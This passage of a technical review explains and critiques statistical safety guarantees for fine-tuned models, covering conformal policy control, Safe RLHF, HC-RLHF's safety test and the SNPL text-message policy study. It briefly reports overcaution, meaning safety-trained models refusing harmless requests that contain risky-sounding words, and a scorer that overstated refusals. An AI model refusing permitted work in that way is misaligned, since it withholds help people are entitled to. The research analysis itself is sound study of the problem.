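Suppose the old chatbot's 400 records include 40 pieces of specific advice, 10 of them harmful. At β = 2, each of the 40 has a weight of 4, so the average is (40 + 4)/404 = 10.9% and this cap fails the test. The largest cap that passes is about 1.74, which allows 37% specific advice and a true harmful share of 9.2%. With only 40 records in the same proportions, the imaginary record has more effect on the average, so the largest passing cap drops to 0.8, specific advice to 21%, and the true harmful share to 5.3%.

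This procedure is a form of conformal calibration, a family of methods that use past losses to bound the expected loss on the next case. Earlier versions mostly dealt with losses that can only fall as the control setting becomes more cautious. Here the average loss can go up and down as β changes, so the search starts at the safe end and requires every smaller β to pass too.

### The exact guarantee

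The same records choose β and supply the evidence for it, so some selection optimism remains. The theorem accounts for it with an extra term:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · s

Here s measures stability by bounding how much β changes on average, relative to its size, when one record replaces another. With α = 0.1 and B = 1, the theorem's bound is 10.9% if s is 1%, and 14.5% if s is 5%. The cap can be quite sensitive when few records are harmful. In the chatbot example, removing one of the ten harmful records raises the cap from 1.74 to 2, although removing a harmless one hardly changes it. The abstract's phrase "provably enforcing the user's declared risk tolerance" is therefore a little stronger than the theorem.

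The proof works because multiplying β by some factor never changes the probability of any action by more than that factor. This is a property of the policy, so it holds no matter how the outside world behaves.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which would take far too long to compute after several rounds of updates. The program instead treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from a sample. The guarantee is approximate in practice, much like that of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm.

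### Four experiments

The first experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* tests a related calibration method, with no change of policy, on answers to medical questions by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Another model divided each answer into claims, and the method deleted those below a confidence threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A higher threshold can increase this share. For example, if an answer has three claims and only the one with the highest confidence is false, a strict threshold leaves only that false claim. Over 25 random splits and 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, the false share stayed at or below the limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives, and often many more. However, the theorem for this method requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, and the false share jumps when the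 method deletes a claim, so the evidence that the method works here comes mainly from the experiment.

In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to label next from data on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It favoured records whose predicted labels were uncertain, while the constraint allowed at most 20% of its choices to be "infeasible". Capping the selection policy kept violations at the limit, and in some cases the resulting model was more accurate than without the cap. The researchers call this gain in accuracy surprising, but they had designed the infeasible records to be unusual and given them noisier labels, so avoiding those records was likely to help.

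The third experiment is closest to fine-tuning a language model. A small model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules, and many possible sequences were invalid. After each round, the researchers scored the model's proposals and trained it further to prefer the better ones. Without a cap, the invalid share soon exceeded 80%. With a cap, α controlled this share, and limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no cap because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones. Allowing 60% of answers to be harmful would make no sense, so this result is more about efficient search than safety.

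The last experiment searched for the highest point of a two-dimensional function with an unknown forbidden region. The safe policy sampled mostly from an allowed area away from the best point. With violations limited to 40% (α = 0.4), the capped method stayed well below the limit at all three settings of the search's randomness, while the standard method exceeded it each time. The capped method also found points that were about as good or better.

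### Average harm or the chance of an unsafe run

A Seldonian algorithm limits how often a run returns an unsafe solution. Conformal policy control limits the expected loss, averaged over both data sets and cases. Suppose an algorithm of each kind produces one chatbot from each of 100 data sets, with a limit of 10% harmful answers and δ = 0.05.

| | Harmful answers in each run | Average over all runs | Runs over the limit |
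|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 2% in 50 runs, 18% in 50 | 10% | 50 |
| Algorithm B | 9% in 95 runs, 60% in 5 | 11.6% | 5 |

Algorithm A satisfies the limit on expected loss, although half its chatbots are unsafe. Algorithm B exceeds that limit and its five failures are terrible, but it satisfies the Seldonian limit. A developer who updates a system hundreds of times and can tolerate a bad version for a while may care most about the average loss. A hospital that will deploy one system for years has more reason to care about the chance that this system is unsafe.

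Each guarantee implies a weaker form of the other. By Markov's inequality, keeping the average harmful share at 0.5% ensures that at most 5% of runs exceed 10%. In the other direction, a Seldonian limit of 10% with δ = 0.05 ensures only that the average is at most 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100% = 14.5%.

### Adjusting a model that someone else trained

According to *Conformal Policy Control*, the greatest difference between the two approaches is that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a third party's model. The Seldonian safety test would almost certainly reject the new chatbot, so the company would have to keep the old one. Conformal policy control would return a usable chatbot that gives more specific advice than the old one.

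But the claim is too strong for the Seldonian framework as a whole, because a Seldonian algorithm also has a candidate selection step, which can turn the third party's model into something safer before the test. Satija and colleagues had already done this in 2021 with a second method. They trained a policy separately, then mixed it with the old one in ten proportions, with the old policy's share ranging from 0% to 90%. They tested the mixtures on held-out data and returned the best one that passed, or the old policy if none did. A mixture of half old and half new would bring the chatbot's harmful share down to exactly 10%. The candidate could also be the capped policy, with β chosen on the candidate data and a larger margin to allow for chance.

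The Seldonian version has to either use additional data for the final test or divide δ among the options. Satija and colleagues divided δ among the objectives but not among the ten mixtures, so their claim that the method fails with probability at most δ doesn't follow from the proof. The probability could be as high as 10δ. The actual increase is probably much smaller, because mixtures of the same two policies share most of their errors. In the grid experiments, this method also failed less than 10% of the time. With the same amount of data, the closeness method improved more on the old policy once the researchers had tuned ε.

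Mixing only requires choosing at random which chatbot answers, so it works even if a company provides nothing but the text of its model's answers. Capping requires the probability of each answer under both models, but it gives zero probability to anything the old policy never does. A mixture still does such things, though less often, and no one can tell from the old records whether they are harmful.

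### When closeness gets in the way

The same exclusion is a drawback if the old policy never tried the best action, because no amount of old data can raise that action's probability above zero. If the old policy tries it occasionally, the action can become more likely in stages, since conformal policy control can use the last capped policy as the new reference. Each round then provides more data on actions that used to be rare.

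A new policy can also inherit the old one's faults. Satija and colleagues require only that the new treatment policy be no worse than the clinicians on either objective. The evidence is strongest for common treatments, but these aren't necessarily the best. If clinicians habitually give too little of a drug, a policy close to theirs will do the same, and the penalty for rare treatments discourages correcting this.

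Distance between policies is also a poor measure of harm. Raising the probability of a fatal overdose from 0.1% to 0.2% barely changes the policy but doubles the deaths. A language model that switches between two equally harmless phrasings may move far from its original policy without affecting anyone. The penalty that developers often use to keep a language model close to its starting point has the same weakness.

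Finally, the search may fail if the old policy is already close to the safety limit. If the old chatbot's answers were harmful 9.9% of the time, about 40 of its 400 records would be harmful. With the imaginary record added, the average would be 41/401, or 10.2%, so even the smallest cap would fail and the old chatbot would stay in use. The new chatbot might be far less harmful, but the search would not reach it because it stops at the first cap that fails.

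## Fine-tuning a language model to be helpful within a limit on harm

Capping and mixing adjust a chatbot after its training, but a developer who controls the training can build the limit on harm into that process instead. The usual starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

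Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

Pr(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95%.

When a request is dangerous, it is ambiguous which response is "better". *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while another follows the instruction in detail. The refusal is less harmful and the detailed answer is more helpful, so an annotator who must pick one has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. However, stronger safety training can make models refuse harmless requests that merely contain risky-sounding words, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes.

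### Separate scores for help and harm

Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators labelled each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for each quality. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model's score, C, is higher for more harmful answers. Rankings alone don't determine the score at which harm begins, because adding the same amount to every score would leave all the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged. They therefore also trained the cost model on the safety labels, which pushed the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

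Ideally, every answer the chatbot could give would have a cost of at most zero. That is very hard to enforce, so the constraint limits the *average* cost instead. The primary objective f is the average reward, and g is the average cost minus the limit.

### A price for harm

Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adaptive penalty weight of the kind that Ramirez and colleagues recommend. Training maximises reward minus λ times cost, and λ changes as training goes on. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, uses a simple version of the update:

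λ ← λ + η · (measured cost − limit), but never below zero

With η = 0.5, a measured harmful share of 30% and a limit of 10%, λ rises by 0.1 at each step. Once the harmful share drops below the limit, λ falls.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe λ as a "shadow price" for harm. They show that, for a fixed λ, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by

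e^((reward − λ · cost) / κ)

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here κ sets how strongly training penalises distance from the original model. Raising λ never raises the average cost of this policy, so a simple search can find the λ that just meets the limit.

Suppose ordinary RLHF turned the old medical chatbot into the new one, with 10% referrals, 20% general advice and 70% specific advice. A quarter of the specific advice is harmful. If the cost model gives all specific advice the same score, λ has to make specific advice 3.5 times less likely relative to the other types to reach the 10% limit. The shares become 20%, 40% and 40%, the same as under the cap with β = 2. If the cost model can identify the harmful quarter, λ only has to make those answers about half as likely relative to the rest, and the chatbot can still give specific advice 67% of the time. How much the limit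 reduces helpfulness therefore depends heavily on the cost model.

Dai and colleagues applied their method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the answers also became more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as the multiplier. The drop in harm can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also added training data, which from the second round included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

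Safe RLHF trains the model towards an average cost at the limit, with no margin for sampling error. When the limit conflicts with helpfulness, the trained model can be expected to exceed the limit about half the time by chance alone.

### A tighter limit during training

Chittepu and colleagues' High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) adds a margin and a held-out test. It measures unwanted behaviour as g(θ) = average cost − τ, where the user chooses a threshold τ of zero or below. The algorithm has three steps.

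1. Split the prompts into candidate data and safety data. The safety set had 4,000 prompts. In an experiment with 72,000 training prompts, that was only about 5% of the total, far less than in the regression algorithms.
2. Fine-tune the model on the candidate data, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a tightened constraint: mean cost + K(δ) × standard deviation ≤ τ.
3. Have the trained model answer the safety prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and apply the usual t-based safety test to g.

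The factor K(δ) has one term for the batch size B, which is the number of answers that training uses at each step, and one for the size of the safety set, n_s:

K(δ) = 4 · t_B/√B + 2 · t_s/√n_s

t_B and t_s are the t quantiles for samples of B and n_s answers. The first term allows for the noise in a small batch and for the many comparisons during training. The second is the usual doubled interval. Chittepu and colleagues chose the coefficients 4 and 2 because they worked well in experiments.

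Each of their four graphics processors (GPUs) handled 16 prompts at a time, with two answers to each, so B = 32. With δ = 0.1,

K = 4 × 1.31/√32 + 2 × 1.28/√4,000 ≈ 0.93 + 0.04 = 0.97

The safety test itself adds only 1.28/√4,000, or about 0.02 standard deviations. In the regression problem's terms, the inflation factor c is about 48, compared with 2 in the tutorial. It is unclear whether B should count the answers on one GPU or on all four. The program also estimated the mean and standard deviation from the latest 256 costs on each GPU, which would justify an even larger B. The margin is generous for any of these choices of B.

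| Answers counted in B | K at δ = 0.1 | K as a multiple of the test's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (one GPU) | 0.97 | 48 |
| 128 (four GPUs) | 0.50 | 24 |
| 1,024 (all stored costs) | 0.20 | 10 |

If training meets the tightened constraint with K = 0.97, the candidate clears the safety test by about 60 standard errors, so failure is practically impossible. The drawback is that the candidate stays almost as far inside the limit with a million prompts as with a few thousand, because the larger term depends on the batch size. In the regression problem, the candidate moved closer to the limit as the data set grew.

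The margin also changes the training target. If costs were normally distributed, the mean plus 0.97 standard deviations would be the 83rd percentile, so a threshold of zero would require about 83% of individual answers to have negative costs. Limiting the average cost to zero would require only about half. HC-RLHF should therefore give fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF even without its safety test.

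For each answer, the tightened constraint amounts to a penalty of

λ · [ C + K · (C − m)² / (2s) ]

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of recent costs. At two standard deviations above the mean, an extra point of cost counts almost three times as much as at the mean. But the squared term also penalises answers far *below* the mean. With K = 0.97, the penalty is lowest about one standard deviation below the mean, so an exceptionally safe answer does slightly worse than a moderately safe one. This is a side effect of treating all variation as risk.

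### When the multiplier has no effect

A Lagrange multiplier only works if it affects the training update, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, can cancel its effect. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) examines this method. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

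Han considers a harmful prompt, where an answer's reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p and p is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful. Raising the multiplier λ increases the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the standardised rewards stay the same. In Han's experiments, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. On held-out prompts, 10.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% for a model trained with no limit on harm. Girgis and de Schaetzen show that with several constraints, changing one multiplier also changes the relative weight of the others.

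One remedy is to leave out the division, and another is to standardise reward and cost separately before applying λ. HC-RLHF avoids the problem because it compares the two answers to each prompt without dividing by their spread.

### Comparisons with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, which have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to compare these models' answers with those of models trained by Safe RLHF. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used 100 prompts per model, while the overall comparison used a separate set of safety-related prompts.

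| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The smallest model followed a similar trend. The lead in helpfulness is too large to be chance, but the lead in harmlessness is less certain. If two models were equally harmless, a difference at least as large as Llama's would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and one at least as large as Qwen's about 10% of the time. The cost model rated 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe, but that is weaker evidence, because training used the same cost model.

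Oddly, answers were more helpful under the stricter limit. Some of the gain may come from the training algorithm rather than the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues specify a new algorithm for HC-RLHF and otherwise follow the Safe RLHF setup, which uses a different one.

Helpfulness and safety may also conflict less than they seem to if a model learns to give partial answers instead of refusing or complying fully. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports this for much larger models. Its training method penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards indirect help, such as a safe alternative. OpenAI's GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than its predecessor o3 on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and more helpful. These results come from human and automated evaluations and carry no guarantee like HC-RLHF's.

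### Thirty trials and five thresholds

Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, each time on 1,000 resampled training examples, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out data set.

Seeing no failures in 30 trials is consistent with the guarantee but only just supports it. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, there would still be a 5% chance of this result. The experiment also provides little evidence about the safety test, because the test never had to reject a model and the algorithm would have returned the same 30 without it. A better check would take one model slightly over the limit and test it on many fresh samples of prompts, to see whether it passes more than 10% of the time. That would take much less computation than 30 training runs, because the same model is used throughout.

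In a second experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B once with each method at five thresholds.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Safe RLHF aims exactly for the limit, so its failures at the strictest thresholds are unsurprising. But a single run can't show how often either method fails, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. The table also doesn't show that HC-RLHF needs its two-part formula, because Safe RLHF might have done as well with a target a point or two below the threshold, which nobody tried.

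The printed algorithm contains an error that matters at these thresholds. It compares the upper bound on the raw costs with zero, but it should compare it with τ, because g is defined as the average cost minus τ. At τ = −9, a model with an average cost of −1 would easily pass even though it is eight points over the limit. The proof has the same flaw, since it treats each raw cost as an unbiased estimate of g, which is true only when τ = 0.

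The 30 trials used τ = 0, and the table of thresholds relies on a separate held-out evaluation, so the error doesn't invalidate either result. But it is more serious than the misprints in the 2019 supplement by Thomas and colleagues, which affected only the search. This error is in the safety test, so a user who copied it with a negative threshold would lose the guarantee.

### What an average can hide

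Even the corrected test limits only the average cost. Suppose 90 of every 100 answers have a cost of −2 and the other 10 have a cost of +15. The average is −0.3, which meets a limit of zero although one answer in ten is very harmful. HC-RLHF's training would steer away from this model, because the standard deviation is 5.1 and the tightened constraint has a value of about +4.6, above the limit. But the safety test adds only 0.1 to the average, so it would accept the model if training produced it.

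In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this kind of problem "safety compensation", because very safe answers to some prompts can make up for unsafe answers to others. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization, penalises violations on each prompt separately.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how often fine-tuning makes a model less likely to give a safe answer. They measure the drop in likelihood for each of 5,000 examples of safe answers, and aim to let no more than 5% of the drops exceed a set threshold. They report better results than earlier defences in tests on models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using fine-tuning data in which half the examples were harmful. However, the limit applies to the examples used in training, so it doesn't guarantee the same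 rate on new prompts.

Two of HC-RLHF's developers later took another approach. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of the trained model's harm scores with the original model's, and can give extra weight to the worst answers. They tested the method with Qwen2.5-3B on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. When an exponential formula gave the worst answers extra weight, GPT-4o mini judged the method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28% of comparisons and more harmful in 20%. With equal weights, the method did no better than Safe RLHF. The researchers didn't compare it with HC-RLHF.

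HC-RLHF's safety test could limit the frequency of harm without new mathematics. If each harmful answer counts as 1 and each harmless one as 0, the t bound applies to the share of harmful answers, as in the first chatbot example. Training could use the same values, because the training method requires only a score for each answer.

### Does the cost model measure harm?

The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so its value depends on how well they reflect actual harm. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used to fix the zero point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single Bradley–Terry score has no absolute meaning and needs separate calibration before it can be used as a safety threshold. In HC-RLHF, τ = 0 therefore doesn't mark the boundary between harmless and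 harmful answers. A threshold can still be meaningful relative to the original model. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, the original model's average cost was about zero, so a limit of −10 required lowering the average by about ten points.

Safety labels don't fully solve the problem. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, point out that six answers to a prompt provide six labels but 15 pairwise comparisons. The comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's cost above zero because the alternatives were even safer. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to keywords. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer telling a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith or wait. Pandit and colleagues instead trained a classifier directly on safe and unsafe labels, and it agreed with human judgements about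 92% of the time.

Errors like these make a chatbot look too harmful, but a cost model can also make it look too safe. In many tasks, a few failures are far worse than the rest. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that Bradley–Terry models tend to learn a more symmetric distribution and so underestimate the average cost. The constraint then appears satisfied when it isn't. Their remedy pushes the scores of unsafe examples well above the threshold. The safety-label terms in Safe RLHF did something similar, but HC-RLHF left them out. Li and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect for chatbots is unclear.

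Han shows that when a scorer's average overstates a rate by b, the Lagrange multiplier pushes the true rate towards the limit minus b. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, with limits of 10% on both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The scorer put the refusal rate at 18% when it was really 2%. The scored rate could meet the limit only if the true rate fell to −6%, so the multiplier kept rising and discouraged refusals that were already rare. This weakened the pressure against harmful answers, whose share fell only from 8.9% to 7.6%. After Han corrected the averages using labelled answers, the share of harmful answers fell to 4.8%. About 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the bias to around one percentage point.

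HC-RLHF's safety test could also use human labels directly. If people judged the candidate's answers to 400 held-out prompts, the guarantee would apply to harm as people judge it. The cost model would then be used only in training, so its errors couldn't invalidate the guarantee. But people disagree about harm, as the 67% agreement in Safe RLHF shows, so developers would still have to decide whose judgements to use.

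The labels must be for the candidate's own answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives accuracy guarantees for automated judges and notes that a new answer-generating model requires a new calculation on fresh labelled data. Fine-tuning produces a new model and pushes it towards answers that the cost model scores as safe, including harmful answers scored as safe by mistake. A cost model that was highly accurate on the original chatbot's answers may therefore be less accurate on the fine-tuned chatbot's.

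*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) addresses a related problem with POSTPI, an algorithm that uses human preferences to give high-confidence guarantees about a policy's performance without direct access to the true reward.

### When the prompts change

A chatbot can pass the safety test and still exceed the limit on harm if users send different prompts from those in the safety set, even when the labels are accurate. Suppose 5% of the prompts in the safety set ask for help with something dangerous, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 40% of these and 1% of the rest. About 3% of its answers are harmful, well below a limit of 10%. If dangerous prompts later make up 30% of the total, 12.7% of its answers will be harmful, although the chatbot hasn't changed. A larger safety set with the same mix of prompts wouldn't have revealed the problem.

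A developer can prepare for moderate changes in the mix of prompts by testing against a lower limit. If no kind of prompt becomes more than twice as common, the harmful share of answers can at most double, so a chatbot that meets a limit of 5% in the test will stay within 10%. This reasoning does not work for HC-RLHF's average cost, because costs can be negative and an average below zero may depend on very safe answers to prompts that later become rare.

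Testing each kind of prompt separately protects against larger changes in the mix of prompts, because a chatbot that stays within 10% on every kind also stays within 10% on any mixture of them. The chatbot in the example would fail this test because 40% of its answers to dangerous prompts are harmful. However, each kind needs its own safety set and a share of δ, and the developer has to know the kinds in advance.

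Neither method covers a new kind of attack. Dai and colleagues looked for attack prompts between rounds and added the successful ones to the training data. This helps fix known weaknesses, but prompts chosen because they defeated one model aren't a random sample of what users will send to the next. Adjusting λ without retraining has the same problem, because λ may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those in use, according to the 2026 work on shadow prices. A developer can repeat the safety test on recent prompts after release, but the tests would have to share δ.

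## Choosing who gets which text message without splitting the data

HC-RLHF had tens of thousands of prompts, so it could set aside 4,000 for its safety test. Setting data aside does more harm when a policy's effects are small compared with the noise, which is common in experiments on app users. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm for this situation, safe noisy policy learning. The algorithm uses every record both to choose a policy and to test it, and limits selection optimism by adding random noise to the choice.

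### Retention, cost and 2,949 policies

In their example, a technology company wants a rule for sending text messages that keeps more users without costing too much. The company ran an experiment that gave each user one of two treatments at random, with equal probability, and recorded user retention and delivery cost. A policy picks a treatment for each user from what the company knows about them. Retention is the primary objective, and the behavioural constraints, which Cho and colleagues call guardrails, compare the new policy with the existing one, θ₀:

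g_j(θ) = (1 − a_j) · V_j(θ₀) − V_j(θ)

Here V_j(θ) is the average of outcome j under policy θ, and a_j is the relative loss the company will tolerate. (The signs are reversed for outcomes where lower is better.) The probability of returning a policy that breaks any guardrail must be at most δ, as in a Seldonian algorithm.

The candidates are a fixed list of 2,949 policies, which is hard for both of the usual designs. With δ = 0.1 and two guardrails, a union bound over the whole list puts the upper bound about 4.1 full-data standard errors above the measured value, so only large improvements pass. Testing a single policy on half the data reduces this margin to 2.3 full-data standard errors, but the search on the other half may pick the wrong policy, because different policies look best on different halves when effects are small. In one run with 500 records, the policy that looked safe on the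 first half failed on the second.

### What noise does to a choice among many

With 100 equally safe candidates and independent measurement errors, selection optimism was about 2.5 standard errors. Suppose the algorithm adds fresh random noise to each measurement before comparing them, then uses the original measurements for the test. The added noise partly determines which candidate wins, so the winner's original measurement overstates its safety by less. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation τ times the standard error, the optimism falls to about 2.5/√(1 + τ²) standard errors.

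The noise also makes it harder to find a candidate that really is better. The last column of the table shows how often the algorithm picks the right candidate when one of the 100 is truly safer than the rest by three standard errors.

| Size of the noise, in standard errors | Optimism if all 100 are equally safe | Chance of picking the one safer candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 36% |
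| 3 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2% |

Searching on half the data also gives a 36% chance of picking the safer candidate, but no optimism carries over to the test. Adding noise is therefore only worthwhile if a small correction to the test can offset the optimism that remains.

### From stability to a guarantee

The correction relies on algorithmic stability, which means that the choice barely depends on any one record. A randomised selection is ε-stable if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible choices,

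Pr(choice from D is in E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(choice from D′ is in E)

Adding Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails on both sides, is an easy way to achieve this. Shifting a Laplace distribution of scale s by Δ changes its density by a factor of at most e^(Δ/s). If changing one record can move a measurement by at most B, adding noise of scale B/ε makes the result ε-stable.

The guarantee follows in three steps.

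1. Imagine that the algorithm chooses on the real data but computes its confidence bounds on a fresh data set of the same size. The choice doesn't depend on the fresh data, so the bounds fail with probability at most δ′, the level at which the algorithm computes them.
2. Now replace the fresh data with the real data. Each record can multiply the probability of failure by up to e^ε, so n records could multiply it by e^(nε). But the effects of independent records mostly cancel, and apart from exceptions with a total probability of ν, the factor is at most exp(nε²/2 + ε√(n · ln(2/ν)/2)).
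3. The probability of failure on the real data is therefore at most δ′ times this factor, plus ν. Setting the total equal to δ gives

δ′ = (δ − ν) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε√(n · ln(2/ν)/2) )

With 12,000 records, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1/√n, ε is about 0.0009. The worst-case factor e^(nε) would be about 57,000, but the factor in step 2 is about 1.2, so δ′ is 0.081. For a single constraint, testing at 0.081 instead of 0.1 widens the interval by 9%, whereas testing on half the data widens it by 41%.

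Step 2 relies on a quantity called max-information, which *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced along with the reusable holdout. The reusable holdout lets an analyst check many ideas on the same held-out data because it usually confirms only that the training result holds up, and otherwise gives a noisy answer. Cho and colleagues don't mention the reusable holdout, but their correction comes from the same line of research.

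### The algorithm

Let M be how far a policy's highest upper bound lies below zero, so a policy with a positive M passes every guardrail. The user chooses ε and k, the maximum length of a short list.

1. Draw a random threshold v from a Laplace distribution of scale 2Bk/ε.
2. Go through the policies one by one. For each, compute M from all the data, add Laplace noise of scale 4Bk/ε, and put the policy on the short list if the result is above v.
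3. Stop when the list has k policies or no policies are left.
4. For every policy on the list, compute the upper bounds again from all the data at level δ′, this time without noise.
5. Among the policies that pass on every guardrail, return the one with the best estimated retention. If none passes, keep the existing policy.

There are two versions. One has a guarantee for any sample size and uses the bound

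U = ḡ + s · √(2L/n) + 3RL/n, with L = ln(3km/(2δ′))

where ḡ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the measurements of g, R is a bound on their range, and m is the number of guardrails. The other version relies on normal approximations, so its guarantee holds only as the sample size goes to infinity. It is less conservative, partly because it takes account of the errors that similar policies share. In the terms used for the earlier algorithms, the finite-sample version is Seldonian and the large-sample version is quasi-Seldonian.

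Both versions assume that the records are independent and that the treatment probabilities are known and never close to zero. They also need a finite list of policies, drawn up without the data that the algorithm will use.

### Results of the text-message study

The company had about 1.2 million records. Most of them went into building the 2,949 policies, which left about 13,000 for choosing and testing. To vary the sample size, Cho and colleagues drew records from these 13,000 with replacement, and they ran each method 300 times per size. They treated the averages in the 13,000 as the true values. The guardrails required retention to be no worse than under the existing policy, which gave everyone the same treatment, and allowed costs to rise by up to 50%. Cho and colleagues set δ = 0.1, k = 10 and ε = 0.1/√n.

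They compared SNPL with a union bound over all the policies and with three splits, which gave the search 25%, 50% or 75% of the data. They adapted the splits from earlier methods, including their own *CSPI-MT* (2024). The table shows how often each method returned a new policy.

| Version | Records | SNPL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample | 1,000 | about 90% | about 60% |
| Finite-sample | 8,000 | about 80% | about 20% |
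| Finite-sample | 12,000 | 99.3% | 34% |

SNPL had the highest rate at every sample size, and at 12,000 records its average gain in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's. Its lead narrowed as the data grew. With 4,000 records and the large-sample bounds, the union bound achieved a larger average gain than SNPL because it could pick the best of all 2,949 policies.

Neither SNPL nor the union bound ever returned an unsafe policy, and neither did the splits when they used the finite-sample bounds. With the large-sample bounds, fewer than 10% of the policies each split returned were unsafe for samples of more than 500 records. In smaller samples, that share reached 44% for the split that kept only a quarter of the data for testing. δ doesn't limit the share of returned policies that are unsafe, so the 44% doesn't by itself show that the split broke its guarantee, but a normal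 approximation is unreliable with so few test records.

The design also treats chance differences among the 13,000 records as real effects. The success rates therefore apply to repeated samples from these records, and could differ in a new experiment on new users.

### An almost random short list

The noise that SNPL requires is so large that it probably hid nearly all the information in the data when the algorithm drew up its short list. Using the study's settings, the finite-sample formula for B gives about 0.00286 at 12,000 records. The noise added to each policy's M then has a scale of

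4 × 0.00286 × 10 / 0.000913 ≈ 125

But retention and cost are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising a policy's M by a full point would increase its chance of beating the threshold only from about 50% to 50.3%. If the program followed the printed formulas, it filled the list almost at random, typically after checking about 20 of the 2,949 policies.

Cho and colleagues point out that the noise shrinks to zero as the data grow. At these settings, however, it would take almost two trillion records to reduce the noise scale to 0.01. Other settings wouldn't have made the selection work either. Even with only one policy on the list and ε five times as large, the scale would still be about 2.7 at 12,000 records.

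A random list can still do well if good policies are common. The company had built its list from more than a million records, so many of the policies were probably improvements. For ten random policies to include a passing one 99.3% of the time, about 40% of all the policies would have to pass in a typical run. SNPL's advantage would then come from testing only ten policies on all the data, while the union bound had to correct for 2,949 tests and the data-splitting methods tested one policy on part of the data. Cho and colleagues contrast the union bound's free choice with "a random subset" when they explain why it did better at 4,000 records.

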